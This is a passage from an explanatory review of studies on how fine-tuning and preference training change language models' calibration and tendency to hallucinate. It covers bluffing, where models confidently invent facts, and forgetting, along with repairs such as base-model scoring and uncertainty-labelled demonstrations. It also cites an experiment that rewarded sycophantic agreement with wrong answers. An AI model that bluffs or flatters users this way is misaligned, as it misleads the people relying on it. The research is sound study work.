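A better test is to measure the same model after each training stage. Nakkiran and colleagues did this with Mistral-7B and two versions of Zephyr, an assistant built on it, one trained with SFT and the other with SFT and then DPO. For each question, they sampled 50 answers at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning. The base and SFT models were both better calibrated than the DPO model, which was significantly miscalibrated.

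He and colleagues also studied Mistral and Zephyr, but measured token confidence on MMLU. Average confidence stayed the same through SFT and rose sharply with DPO. The SFT version was the only post-trained model in their study that kept its base model's calibration. In a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA they followed through AlpacaFarm, an open imitation of the RLHF pipeline, confidence rose during SFT and again during RLHF.

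Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, fine-tuned a LLaMA model of the same size. They measured token confidence on three tasks: continuing ordinary text, producing the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering MMLU questions. SFT generally made calibration worse on all three, and RLHF did not clearly worsen it further.

Tan and colleagues got a third result when they tested Olmo 2 7B, another open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on TriviaQA. The ECE of its token confidence was 0.16 after SFT, 0.20 after DPO and 0.21 after a final stage of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. All three versions were less well calibrated than the base model.

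| Starting model | Confidence measured | After SFT | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Sampled, open questions | Better calibrated than after DPO | Miscalibrated |
| Mistral 7B | Token, multiple choice | Confidence unchanged | Confidence much higher |
| LLaMA 7B, AlpacaFarm | Token, multiple choice | Confidence higher | Confidence higher still |
| LLaMA 7B, Alpaca data | Token, three tasks | Worse calibrated | No clear further change |
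| Olmo 2 7B | Token, trivia | Worse calibrated | Worse again |

Tülu 3 8B shows a similar pattern to Olmo 2. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed Tülu from the base model through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, and reports that its confident errors began during SFT and that the later stages amplified them. The same institute developed both models, so this is not fully independent support.

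Only the two Mistral rows support the claim that SFT does not harm calibration but preference training does, and both rows cover the same model family.

### Why the studies disagree

Mistral's calibration held up well through SFT whether confidence was measured from samples or token probabilities, so the choice of measure doesn't explain that result. The choice matters more for Olmo 2. Under semantic entropy, the sampling-based measure that Tan and colleagues used, Olmo 2's ECE was 0.26 after SFT, 0.20 after DPO and 0.19 at the end of training. Those results alone would suggest that preference training repaired some of the damage.

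Neither measure is ideal for settling the matter. Tan and colleagues' token confidence is a plain average over the whole answer, so it rises with a model's confidence in its phrasing as well as its confidence in its facts. Semantic entropy isn't a probability of being right, even when rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Nakkiran and colleagues' sampled confidence avoids both problems, but they did not measure it for Olmo 2.

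Still, preference training probably doesn't explain all of the decline in the calibration of Olmo's token confidence. When the Olmo 2 base model scored the final assistant's answers, its expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.03. If the base model is about as well calibrated on its own answers, SFT accounts for most of the rise to 0.21.

The remaining difference could come from the base model or the demonstrations. He et al. used the same questions and the same measure for Mistral and LLaMA, and SFT raised confidence in only one of them. Mistral may be more robust, but the two assistants also learned from different demonstrations, and none of these studies fine-tuned both base models on the same set.

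Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA on equal numbers of examples from Alpaca, which an OpenAI model wrote, and OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote. Alpaca harmed calibration more. The researchers suspect that its answers are too alike, though they admit this is largely intuition. When mapped by meaning, Alpaca's answers formed tight clusters, while OpenAssistant's were spread more evenly. Authorship may also matter, because machine-written text tends to be more predictable. A model that learns to match it should become more certain of its next token whether or not the answers are varied.

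He et al. ran a cleaner experiment on a toy task, in which LLaMA had to pick the one option out of four that matched a word given in the question. They trained some copies only on the format of the answer, such as starting with a bracket, and others on the choice of letter, then tested all of them on MMLU. Training on format left ECE and confidence close to those of the base model given worked examples in its prompt. Training on the choice made the model overconfident on MMLU, even though the toy task taught it nothing about the exam's subjects. This happened with both SFT and DPO, but DPO did more harm.

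Cross-entropy favours probabilities that are accurate for the training data, but they may not be accurate elsewhere. In the toy task, the input always contains the right answer, so the loss is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 100%. After SFT, some of that certainty evidently carried over to LLaMA's answers to exam questions, where it was unjustified.

Xie and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which the training questions resemble the test questions. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on identical data with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Both the training and the tests included questions from TriviaQA and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. SFT produced well-calibrated token confidence, while the other two methods made calibration worse. This is some of the best evidence against reward training, because differences in the data can't explain the result.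 However, the use of DPO was not typical, because the rejected answer in each TriviaQA and GSM8K pair was an empty string. The model could therefore lower the loss by raising the probability of any answer relative to an empty one. The starting model had also already been trained as an assistant, so the experiment doesn't show what SFT does to a base model.

The most likely explanation is that SFT pulls a model's confidence towards the level that suits its demonstrations. If the demonstrations pose questions similar to those in the test, and about as hard for the model, calibration should hold or improve. If they mostly teach a style of speaking, as dialogues may have done for Mistral, calibration should change little. Demonstrations full of easy or predictable answers can make a model overconfident on other questions. This explanation fits most of the results, but none of these studies was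 designed to test it across base models.

Preference training has raised confidence more consistently, with one exception. Zhu and colleagues found that RLHF did no further harm to calibration, but they ran it with adapters, which leave the original model's weights frozen. In their SFT experiments, ECE grew by only about 0.001 over repeated passes through the data with adapters, but got visibly worse with full fine-tuning. RLHF may have looked harmless because the adapters limited how much it could change the model.

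A small experiment by Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, has the same limitation. Sahoo used adapters to train Qwen3-8B with a reward for agreeing with planted wrong answers and sounding certain. The reward was designed to do damage, but ECE on MMLU rose surprisingly little, from 0.097 to 0.103, well within the margin of error.

Step-by-step reasoning can also harm calibration without any post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were underconfident when they reasoned before answering school mathematics questions. The most common answer was nearly always right, but it had only a weak plurality because many of the sampled chains of reasoning went wrong in different ways. An assistant that reasons at length may therefore be calibrated differently from its base model partly because of the reasoning itself.

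### How many examples, and how many passes

In nearly all of Zhu and colleagues' SFT runs, calibration got worse as training continued. After one pass through the OpenAssistant data, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than LLaMA had been before fine-tuning, presumably because it had learned how to answer such questions, but its ECE rose quickly in the second and third passes. During pretraining, by contrast, calibration generally improved with more training. Zhu and colleagues infer that a larger and more varied set of demonstrations would harm calibration less, but they didn't test the effect of size because they cut their two datasets to the same size.

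LIMA's demonstrations were varied and mostly written by people, which should help calibration. But its developers updated all the model's weights over as many as 15 passes through the data, and Zhu and colleagues saw calibration worsen after three.

None of the studies in this section measured the ECE of a model trained on a thousand varied demonstrations like LIMA's. The closest in size is *Confident in a Confidence Score*, which fine-tuned six models on 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 examples of a single task: translation, reading comprehension or school mathematics. It measured only how well confidence ranked the answers. The ranking differed significantly with the number of examples in 31 of the 216 combinations of model, task and confidence score. That fell to 13 when the number of training steps was held fixed, so that smaller sets got more passes. These results suggest that the size of a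 small set matters less than how it is used in training.

The paper's main result, that SFT made the ranking worse in 112 of the 216 combinations and better in 104, is probably misleading because the paper seems to have scored several measures of uncertainty as though they were measures of confidence. That would turn many improvements into declines. Entropy falls as a model becomes more certain, and average token probability and average token entropy changed by almost equal and opposite amounts (+0.63 and −0.64 for one model on reading comprehension). Taken by itself, token probability improved in 13 of its 18 combinations, including reading comprehension for all six models. Four of the five declines were in mathematics.

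The same experiments also show signs of overconfidence. Between the first pass and the end of training, 51% of Llama 3.1 8B's reading comprehension answers got worse while the model's confidence in them rose. Only 12% improved while confidence fell. From one pass to the next, confidence tended to rise whether or not the answers had improved.

Sahoo's experiment included a lighter SFT run that used adapters and made one pass over 3,000 trivia questions. ECE on MMLU barely changed, from 0.097 to 0.099. The starting model seems to have been an assistant already, since it corrected planted errors before any further training, so this result is also weak evidence about turning a base model into an assistant. But it suggests that a few thousand factual demonstrations need not harm the calibration of token probabilities if training is light.

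### Repairs after training

Developers can correct a model's confidence without retraining it. In temperature scaling, they choose the temperature $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on questions with known answers. They use this $T$ only to compute the model's confidence, so its answers don't change.

A single temperature should be good at undoing the sharpening that rewards cause. In the earlier example of a perfect grader with $\beta = 0.5$, reward training turned probabilities of 60%, 70% and 90% into 69%, 84% and 98%. A temperature of 1.9 brings those to 60%, 70% and 88%. If rewards have made a pleasant wrong answer more probable than the right one, a temperature can't fix that, because it never changes the order of the answers.

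The best temperature varies with the questions. He et al. fitted one for each of several tasks using only five labelled examples and Llama-2-Chat 70B, and calibration got worse on some tasks. Their own method did better without using the correct answers, by choosing the temperature that brought the assistant's probabilities closest to the base model's. Tan et al. found that a temperature fitted on one set of questions worked badly on others, where ECE averaged 0.09 higher than on the original set.

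BaseCal, a method from Tan and colleagues, makes fuller use of the base model. The assistant writes an answer, and the confidence is the average probability that the base model gives to the answer's tokens. This needs no labelled answers. The table gives the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each repair.

| Questions | No repair | Temperature fitted on labelled answers | Scored by the base model |
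|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Natural Questions | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| MMLU | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Using the base model's scores gave nearly as good calibration as fitting a temperature on trivia and exam questions. On Natural Questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) was still 0.25, so using a base model's confidence doesn't guarantee good calibration.

Scoring every answer twice is slow, so Tan and colleagues also trained a linear map from the assistant's last internal vector to the base model's. Across three assistants and five sets of questions, the map gave an average ECE of 0.19, compared with 0.16 for the full method. If a linear map can recover that much, post-training can't have erased the model's information about its own uncertainty.

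The third repair changes the model itself. Hu and colleagues mix the weights of the base model and the assistant, in the simplest version by taking a weighted average:

$$\theta = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{assistant}}$$

With Llama 3.1 8B and $\lambda = 0.9$, a closely related kind of average scored 51.0% on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, about the same as the assistant's 50.7%. Its ECE was 0.07, compared with 0.20 for the assistant. On the science questions of GPQA, a mix with $\lambda = 0.7$ was more accurate than either parent model and cut ECE from 0.32 to 0.07. Hu and colleagues chose the best mixes using the benchmark results, which slightly inflates the mixes' scores, but they report that an equal mix also works well across benchmarks.

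Unlike the other two repairs, merging changes what the assistant writes. As the base model's share grew, the merged models followed instructions less well and produced more toxic text. Hu and colleagues warn that anyone using the method must test safety again. Both merging and base-model scoring require the base model's weights, which the developers of most commercial assistants don't release.

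## Whether demonstrations of unfamiliar facts cause hallucination

Schulman and Goldberg argued that a true demonstration can train a model to make things up if the demonstration states a fact the model didn't learn in pretraining. Researchers can test this by checking which facts a base model can state correctly before they fine-tune it, then varying how many of the demonstrated facts are ones it couldn't.

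### Varying the share of unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* The model had to answer short factual questions from memory, such as what the capital of a country is. They asked the base model each question many times, with different worked examples in the prompt, and used its answers to sort the facts into four categories.

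| Category | How the base model answers |
|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Its most probable answer is always right |
| MaybeKnown | Its most probable answer is right with some prompts and wrong with others |
| WeaklyKnown | Its most probable answer is always wrong, but random sampling sometimes produces the right one |
| Unknown | It never produces the right answer |

Each training set contained 6,142 questions with correct answers, and the sets differed in how many facts were Unknown. The researchers tested the models when accuracy on held-out questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, and again after 50 passes.

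The models learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When accuracy peaked early in training, they had memorised few of the unknown facts, which had barely reduced accuracy. After 50 passes the models had learned them, and this had lowered accuracy by up to 14 points. Accuracy also fell by up to 6 points on kinds of question that were not in the training set.

The damage grew in proportion to the number of unknown facts learned. Let $N$ be the size of the training set, and let $N_K$ and $N_U$ be the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. Its accuracy on new questions, in percent, was then close to

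$$36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_K}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_U}{N}$$

If half of the examples in a training set are unknown to the model, it would score about 41% after learning only the known half and about 36% after learning everything. Early stopping helps because the model learns most of the known examples first.

### Bluffing and forgetting

These results alone don't confirm Schulman's argument, because two different problems could give a user the same confident false answers. Suppose a model knows who wrote 60 out of 100 books. After fine-tuning, it might bluff, inventing authors for the other 40 instead of admitting that it doesn't know them. Or it might forget ten of the authors it knew and get only 50 right.

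Accuracy in this experiment doesn't directly measure the bluffing Schulman predicted, because the models always gave an answer and inventing an author scores no worse than failing to name one. The fall in accuracy means they lost right answers, which looks like forgetting. Bluffing could still have contributed if the models learned to answer without drawing on what they knew. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate forgetting from bluffing.

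### What a model says when it doesn't know

The clearest evidence on bluffing comes from Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They reasoned that a model can't easily connect an unfamiliar question to its answer. The easiest way to lower the loss on all such examples is to learn one "blind guess" for the whole group. If $U$ is the set of unfamiliar examples and $y_i$ is the demonstrated answer to example $i$, the best blind guess under SFT is

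$$P_{\text{guess}} = \arg\min_P \sum_{i \in U} -\log P(y_i)$$

The solution gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency among the unfamiliar examples.

To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Guessing evenly between B and C gives a loss of 0.69 on each unfamiliar example, compared with 1.39 for guessing evenly among all four letters.

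On new questions about familiar subjects, the model favoured the right letter. As the questions became less familiar, its probabilities moved towards half B and half C, whatever the right answer was. A second model, whose unfamiliar training examples had answers spread evenly across the letters, moved towards a quarter for each. The two training sets differed only in the answers to unfamiliar questions, so those answers must have caused the difference. Kang and colleagues also report supporting results with Mistral 7B.

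On trivia, a model trained to give the true answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. It had learned to respond to unfamiliar questions with a plausible name or date. When the researchers relabelled the unfamiliar training questions "I don't know", the model gave that answer instead. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels at random, the model did not learn when to use them.

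This supports Schulman's claim that the effect of a demonstration depends on what the model knows. The experiments compared fine-tuned models with one another, not with the base model, so they don't show that fine-tuning makes bluffing more common.

Reward models also guess blindly about unfamiliar claims. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether an answer was correct. A model generally rated unfamiliar claims as correct if all the unfamiliar examples in its training were true, and as incorrect if they were all false. Training an assistant with the first kind of reward model would encourage it to invent facts.

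The researchers tested the consequences on biographies and on plot summaries of books and films. They trained one reward model on answers by GPT-3.5, which contained true claims that Llama 2 7B couldn't recognise as true, and another on answers by Llama 2 7B. An automatic fact-checker scored the training answers for both, adding two points for each true claim and subtracting three for each false one. Llama's claims about unfamiliar subjects were mostly false, so the second reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores. The table shows the share of claims that were true in the final assistants' answers.

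| Task | SFT only | Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on Llama's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Plot summaries | 45% | 54% | 80% |

The two assistants trained with reinforcement learning produced about the same number of true facts, but the one whose reward model was stricter about claims it couldn't verify produced far fewer false ones. Replacing demonstrations with rewards therefore helped here, but how much it helped depended on how the reward model scored those claims.

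### Interference between similar facts

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) isolated forgetting by testing models only on facts that the base model had reliably recalled and that did not appear in the fine-tuning data. Any wrong answer therefore counted as forgetting.

One study fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on held-out known facts peaked at 93% within one or two passes over the training data, while the model was still learning the question format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy stayed high when the training set contained no unknown facts, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drop.

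The researchers also trained only part of the network. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and store much of the model's knowledge.

| Weights trained | New facts learned | Held-out known facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | 78% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94% | 78% |
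| Attention layers only | 1% | 93% |
| All, with no unknown facts in the data | (none shown) | 96% |

Training only the attention layers taught the model the task but almost none of the new facts, and the model kept nearly all the old ones. This suits developers who want demonstrations to teach only a way of answering.

For developers who do want the model to learn new facts, Kaplan and colleagues used a form of self-distillation. They first trained the model for one pass on known facts and froze a copy as the teacher. They then trained on all the facts with an extra penalty:

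$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

The penalty keeps the model's token probabilities close to the teacher's, much like the KL penalty in RLHF. Unlike the on-policy methods described earlier, this method trains on the demonstrations' text. Accuracy on old facts fell by only about 2 points from its peak, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as it did with plain SFT. Penalties on changes to the weights themselves were much less effective, leaving accuracy on old facts between 78% and 84%.

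Training on ordinary assistant data did less damage. The same base model answered 82.0% of held-out factual questions correctly before training on 15,000 Alpaca examples. It scored 79.5% after standard SFT, 85.2% after self-distillation and 86.0% after attention-only training. On AlpacaEval, the win rates assigned by a judge model were 52.3% for self-distillation, 50.5% for standard SFT and 47.2% for attention-only training.

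To find the cause of the forgetting, the researchers invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some names were blends of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". They also made two intermediate kinds by replacing one or two tokens of each blended name with identifier tokens. The table gives the results for 10,000 new facts of each kind. They measured the similarity inside the base model before any fine-tuning.

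| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Blends with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Blends with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Blends of real names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

After training on a million new facts, the model lost 39 points when the facts used blended names and no more than 4 when they used identifiers. It learned every invented fact in both cases, so it had the same amount to store, and limited capacity can't explain the difference. Neither can the simplest version of the bluffing account, since the model was trained to assert unfamiliar facts equally often in both cases.

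Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the model's knowledge as a memory that looks up each subject by a vector, $k$. Suppose the model learns a new fact with subject vector $k_{\text{new}}$. To a first approximation, the change in its score for any answer about an old subject is

$$\text{change in score} = \eta \times (\text{a term set by the two answers}) \times \langle k_{\text{new}}, k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

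where $\eta$ is the learning rate and the last factor measures how much the two subject vectors overlap. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also raises its score for Greece when a user asks about Milan, because the two names have similar vectors. If enough new facts push the same way, Greece overtakes Italy.

This account predicts which facts are damaged most, but not by how much. In its fuller form, interference with an old fact grows with the number of new facts times their average squared overlap with it. If the similarities in the table were the overlaps, this product would be at least 200,000 for a million identifiers and at most 10,000 for 10,000 blended names, yet the identifiers did less damage. The measured similarity probably includes a lot that any two names have in common.

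The experiment also doesn't rule out bluffing. It tested only facts that the model had known, so it couldn't detect whether the model became more likely to guess about places it had never heard of. Together with the B-and-C experiment, it suggests that both mechanisms are real and affect different questions.

### A few known facts at the end of training

Models may still store some of the facts they seem to forget. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about 2,000 of these people through further pretraining and kept the other 1,000 unknown to it. They then fine-tuned the model to answer questions about all four kinds of fact.

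When every birth year in the fine-tuning data was new to the model, its accuracy on birth years it had already learned fell from 55% to 25%. Accuracy on the other three kinds of fact barely changed. The same pattern held for the other kinds when their facts were the new ones.

Accuracy on a kind of fact could fall even when few examples of that kind appeared in the training data. The researchers replaced as little as 5% of the examples of one kind with unknown facts. Accuracy declined only gradually as the unknown share grew if they kept the remaining known examples, but it fell severely even at low shares if they removed them, leaving only new facts of that kind. The proportion of new facts in the whole dataset was therefore a poor predictor of the loss in accuracy.

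Dang and colleagues found that after training on unknown facts, the model attended less to the person's name when answering and relied more on the rest of the question. Accuracy fell considerably less when they kept the attention layers' outputs close to what they had been before this training. A model that answers from the form of the question and ignores the name is making something like a blind guess, even about people whose facts it had already learned. Bluffing and forgetting may therefore overlap more than their definitions suggest.

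The errors also spread more to tasks with similar wording than to tasks with the same meaning. After training on unknown facts in one reasoning task, accuracy fell by 17% on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 7% on tasks with the same meaning in different words.

Their remedy, KnownPatch, saves some known facts for the end of training. The researchers first trained on unknown facts only, then finished with known facts that made up 5%, 10% or 20% of the data. With 20%, accuracy came close to that of a model trained entirely on known facts. Even 5% did substantially better than mixing the same examples in at random.

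The remedy also worked for a kind of fact that the final examples left out. For instance, final examples about universities could help a model recall birth years again. This would have been impossible if fine-tuning had erased the birth years, so the model must have kept them but lost much of its ability to recall them.

### Rewriting demonstrations to fit the model

Another approach is to remove the unfamiliar facts before training. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) did this for 3,468 examples from OpenAssistant. GPT-5-mini split each answer into claims and wrote five questions about each factual claim. The base model, Qwen3-4B, answered every question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two of its questions got an answer that agreed with it and no more than two got an answer that contradicted it.

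Seventy-nine percent of the factual claims passed this test of the base model's knowledge. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each answer without the claims that failed, or turned it into a refusal if too little was left.

The researchers fine-tuned the model on either the original or the rewritten answers, then asked it for biographies of 500 people. They judged each claim with an automatic check against Wikipedia. The figures below for unsupported claims follow from the other two.

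| Demonstrations | Declined, of 500 | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | About 9,000 | 36% |
| Rewritten | 252 | 2,561 | About 2,000 | 56% |

Rewriting removed more than three-quarters of the false or unsupported claims, but also half of the supported ones. On a broader set of 500 subjects, the share of claims that were supported rose from 77% to 84%, and the number of refusals rose from 2 to 55. Average scores on coding, mathematics, instruction following and common misconceptions fell by less than a point.

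The rewriting both removed unfamiliar facts and added refusals. To separate these effects, Becker and colleagues ran a second experiment in which every training set had the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. Only the share of known facts in the answers differed.

| Known share of factual claims in training | Declined, of 500 biographies | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 52% |
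| 50% | 13 | 40% |
| 0% | 4 | 39% |

This is some of the best evidence for bluffing. All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the first declined often. In its demonstrations, the answers used facts familiar to the model and the refusals came where it had too little knowledge, so it could learn to refuse when it lacked knowledge. The other two were also trained on answers full of unfamiliar facts, so refusals no longer matched gaps in their knowledge. Answers with half unfamiliar facts were nearly as harmful as answers with only unfamiliar facts. The comparison isn't perfect, because the answers with fewer familiar facts also contained fewer claims overall.

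An earlier method called FLAME trains the base model on its own answers to prompts that ask for facts. It did not help here, with 34% of claims in biographies supported. Those answers contain false claims, and training on them can reinforce the errors. Training on a model's own text may limit forgetting, as the experiments on reinforcement learning and SFT found, but someone still has to remove the false claims.

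### InstructGPT's hallucination figures

The InstructGPT results seem to be evidence against the idea that SFT causes hallucination. Ouyang and colleagues found that plain GPT-3 made things up in 41% of its answers to closed-domain tasks, compared with 21% for InstructGPT. As Huyen pointed out, the model trained with SFT alone made things up even less often than InstructGPT.

In a closed-domain task, such as summarising an article, the answer should use only information in the prompt. If the summary names a company's chief executive and the article doesn't, the labeller marks the name as a hallucination, even if it is right. A model doesn't need to know anything about the company to do the task perfectly.

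Goldberg had already excluded such tasks from the guessing argument, because the prompt contains the facts. Imitation can teach the model to stick to the source, so a low rate of hallucination after SFT is unsurprising on these tasks.

The higher rate after RLHF needs another explanation, possibly the labellers' instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. An extra detail in a summary may therefore have earned it a higher ranking for helpfulness in training, but counted as a hallucination in the evaluation. Closed-domain tasks (summarisation, questions about a given text and extraction) were also rare, making up about 9% of the prompts used for the reward model, so it saw few examples of what they require.

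The size of the model might matter too. The comparison pools models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters because there was too little data to separate them in the main analysis, so the pooled rates don't establish that RLHF made the largest model worse than SFT did. On TruthfulQA, human raters generally judged the RLHF models more truthful and informative than GPT-3, but the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

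Tests of factual recall can give the opposite result. Becker and colleagues asked the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct for the same 500 biographies after each stage of training.

| Stage | Declined, of 500 | Supported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9 | 4,638 | 31% |
| DPO | 200 | 5,230 | 46% |
| Reinforcement learning | 229 | 4,860 | 52% |

The later stages cut the number of unsupported claims from about 10,500 to about 4,500 without reducing the number of supported ones. On the broader set of subjects, however, the share of supported claims rose only from 78% after SFT to 79% at the end. Each stage also added new data, so these figures don't show that reward training is better than SFT at preventing hallucination in general.

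### What this means for a thousand demonstrations

A thousand demonstrations contain few facts compared with the training sets in these experiments, which should limit forgetting. Suppose each of LIMA's examples made ten factual claims and 5% of those claims were new to its base model. The dataset would then contain 500 new facts on many different subjects. Kaplan and colleagues found that training on a thousand new facts about name-like places could lower accuracy by several points, but those facts and the test were all about which country a place is in. Scattered facts about cooking, physics and travel should interfere with one another much less.

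Many passes over the demonstrations increase the risk, because most of the harm from forgetting comes after the model has memorised the new facts. LIMA's developers chose a version from between the fifth and tenth passes, the range where accuracy peaked in the study by Gekhman and colleagues. This is only mildly reassuring, because Qwen2.5-1.5B was already losing old facts after one or two passes in one experiment, and had learned about half of the new facts after three in another. How much a model memorises depends on its size and learning rate as well as the number of passes. A developer would do better to test whether the model can recite the unfamiliar facts in its demonstrations than to count passes.

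Stopping training early probably does less to prevent bluffing, because a model can learn to always give an answer without memorising any particular one. The refusals in LIMA's training data were responses to harmful requests, so they did little to teach the model to decline questions it couldn't answer correctly.

A set of only a thousand examples may also include just a handful on some subjects, and all of those may be unfamiliar to the model. Dang and colleagues found that when every example of one kind of fact was new, a single training pass cut accuracy on that kind of fact by about half. They used far more examples of each kind than LIMA would have, though, so the effect in a varied set could be smaller.

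Training only on facts that the model always recalls correctly isn't ideal either. Gekhman and colleagues found that training on MaybeKnown facts gave better overall accuracy than HighlyKnown ones, perhaps because it gave the model practice at recalling facts it was less likely to get right. They point out that this qualifies the superficial alignment hypothesis. Their training set was six times the size of LIMA's and its format was simpler, yet the choice of facts still affected how well the model used what it had learned in pretraining.

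Checking a small set of demonstrations against the base model is at least practical. If each demonstration makes ten factual claims, the method of Becker and colleagues would need about 100,000 short answers from the base model for a thousand demonstrations, and about 100 million for a million. But Becker and colleagues used GPT-5-mini, a post-trained assistant, to write the questions, judge the answers and rewrite the demonstrations. Developers who want a set free of any influence from earlier preference training would have to have people do that work.

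## Teaching a model by demonstration to admit uncertainty

Demonstrations written without regard to what a model knows teach it to guess. A developer can instead test what the model knows first, then write demonstrations in which it answers the questions it usually gets right and admits uncertainty on the rest. The training is still plain SFT, so if this works, imitation can correct the guessing that its critics say it causes.

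### The recipe

The developer starts with questions that have known answers. The model answers each question, preferably many times, and a person or program grades the answers. The share of correct answers estimates the model's chance of getting that question right.

The developer then writes a demonstration to match how often the model is right. If the model names a prize winner correctly in 48 of 50 attempts, the demonstration gives the name without a hedge. If it is right in 30, the demonstration gives the name and adds a hedge or "60% confident". If it is never right, the demonstration declines to answer. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) uses one fixed "I don't know" reply for such questions.

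If a model gets a question right 60% of the time, an estimate of that rate from fifty attempts has a standard error of about 7 points, and one from ten attempts about 15. Even a single attempt per question can be useful if the developer labels the question "sure" when the model got it right and "unsure" when it got it wrong. Among questions that look alike to the model and that it gets right 60% of the time, 60% will be labeled "sure", so cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives "sure" a probability of 60%. An ideal imitator copies its demonstrators' tone for the same reason, but here the tone depends on the model's own record. The user still loses some of the information, because the model has to write one word or the other.

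Demonstrations of admitting uncertainty fit only one model, because the right reply depends on what that model knows. Developers can reuse LIMA's thousand examples on any base model, but they would have to relabel the uncertainty demonstrations for each one. The "I don't know" labels need to match the gaps in the model's knowledge, since Kang and colleagues found that placing the same number of them at random did not teach a model when to use them.

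### Early tests

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained the largest GPT-3 to write a confidence such as "61%" after its answers to arithmetic questions. They had GPT-3 answer 100 questions of each type, such as adding numbers of a given length, and used its accuracy on that type as the confidence label for all 100. This gave about 10,000 examples, all from addition, subtraction and closely related tasks. The labels were crude, because an easy question of a difficult type got a low confidence.

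The tests covered multiplication and division, and questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. The table gives Brier scores for the model's confidence, where lower is better.

| Source of confidence | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated, after fine-tuning | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Probability of the answer, no fine-tuning | 0.374 | 0.104 |
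| The same confidence every time | 0.341 | 0.153 |

The stated confidence was clearly best on the first set. On the second set, it did no better than a constant confidence level and worse than GPT-3's untrained probabilities.

GPT-3 needed far fewer than 10,000 examples to learn the task. With 50 examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, its confidence was almost as well calibrated as after fine-tuning, although the researchers measured it by averaging over GPT-3's five most probable tokens instead of taking the number it wrote. Lin and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 already had some internal sign of which answers were doubtful, and that the examples showed it how to use that sign. The names of the five confidence levels hardly mattered, and GPT-3 did very slightly better with arbitrary names like "john" and "sam" than with names running from "lowest" to "highest".

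A model trained to hedge can be only moderately less accurate when it hedges than when it doesn't. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) trained GPT-3 to add a hedge when its leading answer had a low probability. The model was right 74% of the time when it hedged and 83% when it didn't. When trained to add expressions of certainty instead, it was right 79% of the time with or without them.

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) introduced *R-Tuning*, the best-known version of the recipe for factual questions. They asked a base model each training question once, then fine-tuned it on the correct answers, followed by "I am sure" where it had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. The "unsure" demonstrations still train the model on facts that are new to it, so they may not avoid the forgetting that such training can cause.

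R-Tuning generally helped larger models rank their right answers above their wrong ones. Average precision measures this ranking. On MMLU subjects outside the training data, LLaMA-13B's average precision was 77 out of 100 after R-Tuning, compared with 67 after ordinary SFT. The 3-billion-parameter model barely improved, and LLaMA-7B got slightly worse on new topics in another dataset.

Zhang and colleagues also used unanswerable questions, which a model should refuse to answer. These are the refusal rates on one set of such questions, from the SelfAware benchmark. The prompts for the first two versions of each model included permission to refuse.

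| Model | Base model | Ordinary SFT | R-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 19% | 5% | 91% |
| LLaMA-7B | 17% | 35% | 95% |
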